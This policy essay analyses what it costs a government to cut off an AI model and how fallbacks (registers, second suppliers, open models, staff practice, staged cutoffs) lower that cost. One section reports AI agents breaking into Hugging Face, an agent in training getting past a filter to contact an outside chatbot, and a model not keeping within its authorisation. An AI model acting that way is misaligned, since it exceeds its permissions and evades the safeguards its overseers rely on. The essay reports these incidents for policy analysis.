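In *Friendly Fire* (2020), the economists Matthieu Crozet and Julian Hinz compared trade after the sanctions with the trade they would have expected without them. The Western countries lost a little under $2 billion of exports a month, and Germany lost the most. Most of the lost sales were of goods that Russia hadn't banned. Crozet and Hinz attribute much of this to problems with trade finance, the bank credit and guarantees that exporters rely on. A company that was free to sell a machine to Russia might not find a bank willing to handle the payment.

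A cutoff of payments to an AI company could spread the same way. If the minister freezes one of its accounts, cautious banks may also refuse payments for services she meant to leave alone, and her own hospitals could lose those services.

Lost exports overstate the loss to the economy, because firms can sell some of the goods elsewhere. Even the full $2 billion a month was less than 0.1% of the sanctioning countries' output. The EU's main economic sanctions had to be renewed every six months, and any member government could have blocked the renewal, but none did. The sanctions were still in force when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and the EU then greatly expanded them.

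Exporters complained, particularly in Germany, but their losses were spread over many industries and countries, and they had no election like the American one in 1980 in which to punish the government responsible. The EU had also avoided the most expensive measure by leaving Russian gas out of its sanctions.

### China's rare earths

Rare earths are 17 metals, some of which are essential for the strong magnets in electric motors. In 2010, China mined about 97 percent of the world's supply. That September, Japan arrested the captain of a Chinese fishing boat that had collided with Japanese patrol ships near disputed islands. Traders soon reported that rare-earth shipments to Japan had stopped. China denied imposing an embargo, but the disruption lasted about two months. Japan released the captain within days of the first reports, though it was also under diplomatic pressure.

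China lost little at first, because rare earths were a tiny part of its exports. It had also cut its export quotas for all countries, and prices soared in 2011. Buyers responded by using less and looking for other suppliers. Japan financed the Australian mining company Lynas, and the American company Molycorp reopened a mine in California. Over the following decade, China's share of Japan's rare earth supply fell from about 90 to about 60 percent. China dropped its quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

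Once supplies recovered, rare earth prices collapsed, and the American mining company Molycorp went bankrupt in 2015. China also kept most of the world's refining, so ore from new mines often went there for processing. Customers who find a second supplier in a crisis may go back to the first afterwards if it is cheaper.

China could therefore do the same thing again. In April 2025, during a trade war with the United States, it required export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made with them. Its magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford had to stop work at a Chicago factory for about a week. China announced much broader controls in October. After President Xi Jinping met President Trump at the end of that month, China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States suspended some of its own restrictions and lowered tariffs.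 China kept the April licensing rules.

The United States also tried to avoid another bankruptcy like Molycorp's. In July 2025, the Pentagon agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, which now owns the California mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. A Chinese price cut is therefore less likely to close the mine.

China's losses at home don't seem to have ended the controls in either year. In 2025, China eased them in return for concessions. Its experience is more relevant to an AI company that might suspend service, or a country that sells chips, than to a minister who would be cutting off AI to her own country's hospitals.

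### Governments that shut down the internet

On 8 January 2026, during nationwide protests, Iran's government cut off almost all internet access and kept most people offline for weeks. This is a closer comparison for the minister because the government stopped a service its own economy used.

Published estimates put the cost at a little under $40 million a day, or very roughly 4 percent of what Iran produces in a day. These estimates are weak. A widely used source is an online calculator from NetBlocks, a group that monitors internet access. It calculates the cost of each day of a shutdown from national statistics, such as GDP and the size of the digital economy, rather than from the measured losses of shops and factories.

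The method overstates the cost by counting delayed business as lost, as some estimates for outages do. But it can also understate the cost by missing people who sell clothes or cakes through social media and don't appear in official statistics. For Iran, the dollar figure also depends on which of several exchange rates the researcher uses.

A better estimate of the cost probably wouldn't have changed the Iranian government's decision to shut down the internet. The government feared losing power, and the people who lost their income couldn't vote it out. The shutdown also made it harder for them to organise. Iran had spent years building a domestic network meant to keep banks and government offices working without the outside internet.

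### AI developers that stopped their own models

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for models it was preparing to release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Six days after restarting that run, it began releasing a new model, GPT-6 Astra.

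OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in a training run got past a filter on the 20th and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The company ended the run and said it would also pause other training and testing of its most capable models, and their use with tools. The Associated Press reported this as a pause in training, though the wording could cover more. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards, but gave no date.

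A few days later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

OpenAI evidently kept serving customers, since its revenue held up through November. It gave up time and perhaps some of its lead over competitors, and nobody has published an estimate of that loss. Anthropic made a similar choice in the summer, when it halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

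These pauses show that a developer will sometimes delay its next product over safety concerns. They are much weaker evidence about whether it would withdraw a model that hospitals already use, because no customer had built anything on GPT-6.1 Astra yet, as with the limited release of GPT-5.6.

### When senders accept the loss

Hufbauer and colleagues give their highest score for sender cost in only six of the 174 cases. These are the two world wars, the Arab League's boycott of Israel, the Soviet Union's break with China in 1960, Indonesia's confrontation with Malaysia, and the first months of the embargo on Iraq after it invaded Kuwait. In all six, the sender saw the target as a military enemy or rival.

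Senders seem to accept a large loss most reliably when they fear for their security, but accepting it doesn't guarantee success. Hufbauer and colleagues credit sanctions with success in only two of the six cases, the world wars, and only in weakening the enemy's armed forces. Among all their cases with that aim, successful sanctions cost the sender more on average than failed ones, but they cost less when the sender had another ambitious aim, such as making a country give up territory.

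A small loss can still end a policy if it falls on people with influence. Hufbauer and colleagues compare sanctions to an unfair tax, because the industries that lose trade pay for a policy meant to benefit the whole country. American farmers could help vote out a president over a grain embargo, but Iranian shopkeepers had no such power over a government that had cut off their internet. In a cutoff of AI, hospitals and banks would have political influence more like that of the farmers.

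Some analysts think a sender can show it is serious by accepting a high cost. Hufbauer and colleagues doubt this, because protests from the people who bear the cost may drown out the signal. The minister would avoid some of those protests by removing the system from her own ministry first, since her staff are less likely to campaign against her.

Senders also accept losses they expect to be brief, as OpenAI did in August, but they may misjudge how long a dispute will last. Of the TIES cases with a known end date, about half ended within a year and three-quarters within 2.7 years. Those figures are only a rough guide because they include threats and minor trade disputes. If the company learns that the minister can tolerate only three weeks of losses, it may decide to wait.

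## Making a cutoff affordable before it is needed

In the dispute between the minister and the AI company, a fallback made an empty threat credible by reducing the cost of a cutoff from $120 billion to $24 billion. In practice, a fallback consists of contracts, machines and trained people, which somebody has to pay for even in years when nothing goes wrong.

### Finding out who depends on the model

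The minister needs a register of critical uses before she can spend money sensibly. It should record which organisations use which model, for what task, through which suppliers, and how long they could manage without it. Without the register, she can't distinguish a hospital whose patients would die in a cutoff from one that uses the model only to write its newsletter.

European financial firms already keep something similar. Since January 2025, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 on digital operational resilience for the financial sector* (2022), usually called DORA, has required banks, insurers and others to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. The EU's three financial supervisors used these registers in November 2025 to choose which suppliers to oversee directly, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party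 providers* (2025). They also considered how easily firms could replace each supplier. A supervisor with thousands of registers can also see when many banks have chosen the same backup.

DORA covers AI companies without naming them, because a bank's AI provider is a technology supplier like any other. The supervisors' list of 19 critical suppliers includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, which all sell access to AI models. At the start of December 2026, the list included no company that mainly makes AI, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, according to CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*. The official in charge of DORA oversight said AI companies would probably meet the criteria for the list in future, but gave no date.

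A similar register for hospitals would mostly require staff time, perhaps a few weeks at each hospital to set up and a few days every quarter after that. It would fail if its entries went out of date or if it left out models hidden inside other companies' software. Outside suppliers caused a third of the technology failures in the first annual DORA report (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*), so a list of only the hospital's own systems would miss a good deal.

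To test the register, engineers can block all traffic to the model in a test copy of the hospital's systems and note everything that stops. Anything that stops but isn't on the register is a gap. The minister should keep the register secret, since an attacker, or the company, could use it to find where the country is weakest.

### Somewhere else to send the work

A second supplier is the simplest fallback. The hospital pays for a contract, connects its software to both models and checks that the second one sorts scans acceptably. The US government has adopted this approach for its security agencies. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told them to use models from diverse suppliers, and by then the Pentagon was already replacing one supplier with several.

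The contract can still fail if it sets a price but doesn't guarantee capacity, so the hospital should buy a guaranteed number of requests per hour. The hospital can test the arrangement by sending the second supplier 5% of its scans every day, and all of them on one day each quarter.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend having at least two independent suppliers, preferably under different governments, and an openly available model. Once a hospital has a copy of the model, nobody can withdraw it, but the hospital needs machines to run it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3, the large open model it released in July 2026.

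Assuming a chip rents for $3 an hour, 64 chips cost about $1.7 million a year, and a hundred such sets cost about $170 million. Woodward and Rogoyski give a similar range, from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, for a country that wants to run models for its government and essential services on machines it controls.

Many users of open models don't control the machines they run on. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a survey of start-ups backed by the investment firm Y Combinator, in which nearly half of those that replied did most of their AI work with open models. These start-ups mainly used American hosting companies or their own hardware. A start-up that relies on a hosting company can lose an open model as quickly as a closed one. Access to new open models isn't guaranteed either, because in July 2026 the United States was reportedly considering limits on Chinese ones.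 Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise keeping a copy within the country, along with enough machines to run it. The minister can test this by disconnecting a site from the outside internet and having it handle a normal day's work.

Until a cutoff, researchers could use the reserved machines at a low price, on condition that they leave within an hour when one begins. The risk is that after a few years the country won't be able to interrupt the researchers' work either.

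The EU's gas-storage law is a useful model for such a reserve because it puts the duty on governments and sets a target that outsiders can check. As amended in 2025, it requires EU countries to fill their storage sites to 90 percent at some point between 1 October and 1 December each year until 2027. They can miss the target by up to 10 percentage points if market conditions are difficult. Countries without storage sites must arrange to store gas elsewhere, normally at least 15 percent of their annual use.

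In 2022 a company acting for the German government bought gas at close to record prices to fill storage sites, and later sold much of it at a loss. German gas users paid a levy until the end of 2025 to cover the cost. A government that waits for a crisis to reserve computing power would probably overpay too.

The 90 percent target is a share of storage capacity, so it doesn't rise when people use more gas. AI use is growing much faster than gas use, so the minister should set her reserve as a percentage of the AI services that critical users bought in the previous quarter.

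### People who can still do the work

Some tasks need people as the fallback, either because no other model is approved or because the cutoff covers every model. Staff keep a skill by using it, so the hospital could have each radiographer work without AI one day in ten. If they are 20 percent slower on those days, the department loses 2 percent of its capacity. In 2013, the American aviation regulator similarly encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because it was worried that autopilots were eroding their skills.

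Practice days can give a false sense of security. A radiographer may sort ordinary scans well but miss the unusual one that the model would have caught, and younger staff may need training before they can work without the model. The hospital should test staff on difficult past cases with known outcomes and compare the results with those from before it adopted the model. If the results get worse every year, practising one day in ten isn't enough.

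### Rehearsing the switch

DORA also requires firms to plan how they would leave suppliers that support critical or important functions. Under Article 28, firms must be able to end these contracts without disrupting their business. The plans must be documented, "sufficiently tested" and periodically reviewed, according to extracts from the regulation published by Unified Compliance.

A right to leave a provider is of little use to a firm without a replacement. RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms* suggests asking whether a firm can switch before the function that relies on the service has been down for too long. Suppose a bank can manage for two hours without screening card payments. Its engineers can connect a second model in ten minutes, but its risk committee takes three days to approve it. The bank fails the test and should get the approval now,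 before it needs to switch. FinTech Global's *DORA compliance* points out that a register has no place to record the order of the steps or the names of the people who will carry them out, so it won't reveal this problem.

Even a good DORA plan may fail if a government orders the cutoff. Under DORA, contracts for important services should include a transition period in which the old supplier keeps working while the customer moves. A supplier whose government has ordered it to stop can't do that. Woodward and Rogoyski note that existing continuity plans had not addressed the risk that the American order created in June 2026, when the supplier's systems still worked but the law forbade it to provide them.

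The European Supervisory Authorities' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks from frontier AI* (2026) suggests that firms list their AI components, test their plans for several systems failing together, and keep backups that aren't exposed to the same risks as the original systems. But the advice is mainly about criminals using AI to attack banks, and its examples are not requirements. It also puts no new legal duties on AI companies, according to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA*.

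Rehearsals slow work for a day or two, and some will cause real mistakes. They can easily be too gentle, and probably are if they never turn up a fault. If a hospital switches models on a quiet Sunday with extra engineers on duty, it learns little about how it would cope on a busy winter weekday. It also learns little by rehearsing alone, because in a real cutoff every other hospital will be calling the same second supplier. The minister should have a whole region switch on a working day, and announce only the month in advance.

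### Cutting in stages, by rules fixed in advance

The minister can also reduce the economic cost of a cutoff by letting critical users keep their access. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes how an AI company can restrict a model found to be dangerous after release. Before shutting the model down, the company can block particular users, limit the number of requests per hour, disable features or forbid certain uses. It can also keep a list of safety-critical customers who retain access when others lose it.

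A staged order might begin by stopping the company from accepting new customers. After a week, the company would halve the number of requests that customers not on the list can make, and after another week it would serve only those on the list. Each stage would need a date and a condition for lifting it.

The company has to prepare its systems to tell these users apart. In June 2026 it couldn't distinguish users by nationality. The list will also grow, because trade associations will argue that their members are critical. The minister could cap it at perhaps a tenth of total use, so that each new entry has to replace another. She can test the arrangement by asking the company for the names of everyone who would still have service at each stage, then phoning a few users who weren't named.

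The list has a more serious weakness if the model is dangerous. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' invented scenarios, a company decides against keeping its critical customers connected because attackers could break into their accounts and use the model from there. Critical users therefore still need a fallback for the final stage.

Fixing the triggers in advance saves time in an emergency and makes it harder for the minister to back down. A rule might say that the first stage begins when an independent laboratory confirms that the model can help design a biological weapon, or when a company misses a deadline for repairing a confirmed fault. O'Brien and colleagues suggest automatic triggers for harms that would come too fast for people to react, and human judgment for dangers nobody foresaw. They also mention the cord that any worker in a Toyota factory can pull to stop the production line.

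A trigger will sometimes set off a cutoff by mistake. With the fallback, the 60-day cutoff in the example costs an average of $0.4 billion a day, so a three-day false alarm would cost about $1.2 billion. Without the fallback, it would cost $6 billion. Both figures are probably too low, because the first days are the most expensive. A country with a good fallback can therefore afford a more sensitive trigger. The minister can check how sensitive the trigger is by applying it to the records of past incidents and counting how often it would have fired.

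A company that knows the threshold may stay just below it, so somebody also needs the authority to act on dangers the rules don't cover. Some rules can't be enforced yet. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rate the technology for restricting AI at the level of a data centre as ready for use, but they put chips that enforce limits themselves in their lowest category, for technology without working prototypes.

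The plans authorities make for bank failures are a model for organising all this. In the EU, authorities must write a resolution plan for each bank that identifies the functions the economy can't do without and explains how to keep them going. If a bank's structure would obstruct the plan, they can make the bank change it. The law doesn't name AI companies, but authorities have to consider the technology a bank relies on when they write its plan.

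A plan for an AI company would specify which services must continue, who could run the model if the managers left, and who would pay the cloud bill in the first month. Even with a plan, the authorities may not dare to use it. Switzerland had one for Credit Suisse, but when the bank was close to collapse in March 2023, the government instead arranged its sale to a competitor with state support.

### What the fallback is worth

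Suppose all these preparations together cost the country $3 billion a year and reduce the loss from a cutoff from $120 billion to $24 billion, a saving of $96 billion. As insurance, they pay for themselves if

yearly chance of a cutoff × $96 billion > $3 billion

which means a chance above about 3.1 percent, or one cutoff every 32 years.

The minister should count every event that could take the service away for two months. A foreign government could order a cutoff, as the American government did in June 2026, and so could a judge. The company could also go bankrupt or suffer an attack. Short outages count only in part, because the fallback saves much less in an afternoon than over two months.

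This calculation is not very sensitive to flaws in the fallback. In the earlier example, a 7 percent chance that every rival would fail at once was enough to make the threat no longer credible. Here the same chance lowers the average saving from $96 billion to about $89 billion, and the chance of a cutoff needed to justify the cost rises only from 3.1 to 3.4 percent. An imperfect fallback can therefore be worth buying even if it is too weak to support a threat. The price of the preparations matters more, because if they cost $10 billion a year, the chance of a cutoff would have to be above 10 percent to justify them.

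The fallback is valuable both as insurance and as a way to make the threat of a cutoff credible. If it makes the threat credible, the company complies, and the country avoids $30 billion of harm without any cutoff. Suppose that each year there is a 2 percent chance of a long loss of service that the minister can't prevent, and a 4 percent chance of a dispute like the one with the company. The fallback is then worth an average of $1.9 billion a year for protecting against the loss of service and $1.2 billion a year for settling disputes. Together these benefits just cover its cost, though neither would alone.

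When the threat works, nobody uses the fallback. After ten years, the country will have spent $30 billion on machines and practice days without ever having a cutoff. A finance ministry official looking for savings will propose cancelling the programme, and its supporters will have trouble proving what it prevented. Their best evidence will be the results of the practice days.

### Why firms prepare too little

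Some firms buy a fallback themselves. Woodward and Rogoyski say that changing prices, better models from competitors and withdrawn services have already led many organisations to use several suppliers. But a firm that does this to get a better price has no reason to pay for idle machines or for staff who practise working without AI.

Suppose that 1,000 firms could each spend $3 million a year preparing for a cutoff, and that each firm's preparation would save $96 million if one happened. A third of that saving would go to the firm, and the rest to its customers, its suppliers and people further away, such as a florist whose card payments would otherwise fail. Preparing is worthwhile for the country if the yearly chance of a cutoff is above 3.1 percent, but the firm saves only $32 million, so preparing is worthwhile for the firm only if the chance is above 9.4 percent. If the chance is 5 percent,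 the country would be better off if all 1,000 firms prepared, but none of them would, because each would spend more than it could expect to save.

Like the hospitals that accepted the company's discounts, the firm also ignores how its choice affects the minister's threat to cut off the model. It may even gain from being unprepared when other firms are too. If so many banks depend on the model that the minister will never dare to cut it off, a bank that pays for a fallback wastes part of that money.

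Competition makes this worse. A firm with a profit of $50 million gives up 6 percent of it to prepare, while a rival that doesn't prepare can use that money to lower its prices. AI companies face similar pressure. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a developer that withdraws a risky model may lose customers to a less careful competitor.

A legal duty such as DORA's removes much of the disadvantage, because every bank in the EU has to pay. It doesn't help a software firm that competes with companies in countries without one. The government could instead pay for the parts that mostly benefit others, such as reserved computing power, and leave firms to pay for their own second supplier. It would have to check that they had one, since a firm could take the money and let the contract lapse.

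### Backups that share the fault

The most practical objection is that the fallback may fail along with the original. Security specialists quoted by Daily Sabah after the Microsoft outage of November 2026 warned that backups and alternative suppliers can share the same weaknesses. Two products with different names may share a cloud provider or use the same model.

The minister can find many of these overlaps by comparing registers, and more by switching off a cloud provider's services in a rehearsal, but she can't remove them all. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index in which the 50 highest-ranked general-purpose models all come from the United States or China, and those two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power behind such systems. A European hospital can choose suppliers under these two governments but will struggle to find one under a third.

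The fallback may also have the fault that led to the cutoff. Suppose the minister bans a model because it helps people break into computer networks, and the hospitals switch to Kimi K3. British and American government testers found in July 2026 that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting such attacks, though it was less capable than the leading American models. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated break-in, compared with 28.5 for the American models.

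So the minister needs more than one kind of fallback. O'Brien and colleagues list an earlier model, ordinary software and human operators. An open model suits a cutoff over unpaid invoices, because nothing is wrong with the AI. If the model itself is the danger, she should use ordinary software and people for the few tasks that can't wait, and accept that others will stop until somebody has tested the replacement. O'Brien and colleagues add that for some tasks, such as deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, limiting the role of AI from the start may be safer than relying on a fallback.

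### Cheap cutoffs and bad reasons

A government that can cut off AI cheaply may do so too often. No minister would disconnect a company for publishing embarrassing information about her if it cost $120 billion. She might if preparation had reduced the cost to $2 billion and most of it fell on opposition voters. Iran's domestic network, for example, made it easier for the government to cut its citizens off from the rest of the internet.

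Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures for halting dangerous AI, which include espionage and tracking researchers, would greatly expand government authority. They reply that controlling dangerous AI once people are using it would require much more intrusive measures and might not work. This is a reasonable defence of acting early against a catastrophe, but it does little to justify giving a minister more power in a dispute over bank records.

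The preparations don't all increase that power equally. The hospital controls its contract with a second supplier or its copy of an open model, and either one also protects it from a cutoff by a foreign government or the AI company itself. The authority to order a cutoff is the dangerous part, and parliament can limit it separately. Parliament could require the minister to publish her reasons and the government to compensate users, let a court review the order within days, and make the order expire after 60 days unless parliament votes to extend it.

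Each of these limits weakens the threat a little, because the company may hope to win in court or in parliament. The expiry date would matter most if the company could wait out the 60 days. If the harm were serious enough, parliament would probably extend the order, and the company would have to take that into account.

### Dependence that outgrows the fallback

Preparation can also fall behind. Suppose the reserved machines can do 80 percent of the critical work today. If that work grows by 50 percent in a year and the reserve doesn't, the machines will cover only 53 percent of it. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues expected the problem to get worse as more people used the models and as they used them for more sensitive tasks.

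Progress in AI partly offsets this. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. A fallback as good as today's model would therefore soon be much cheaper for the hospital to provide. But the hospital will probably give next year's model harder work, and a fallback that can sort scans may not be able to plan a course of treatment.

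The minister has the best chance of keeping up if she checks for a fallback before each new critical use begins. A hospital that wants a model to plan treatment would first have to run a ward for a week on its intended fallback. This would delay some useful treatment, and the hospital would be right to complain, but a delay does less harm than withdrawing the model later.
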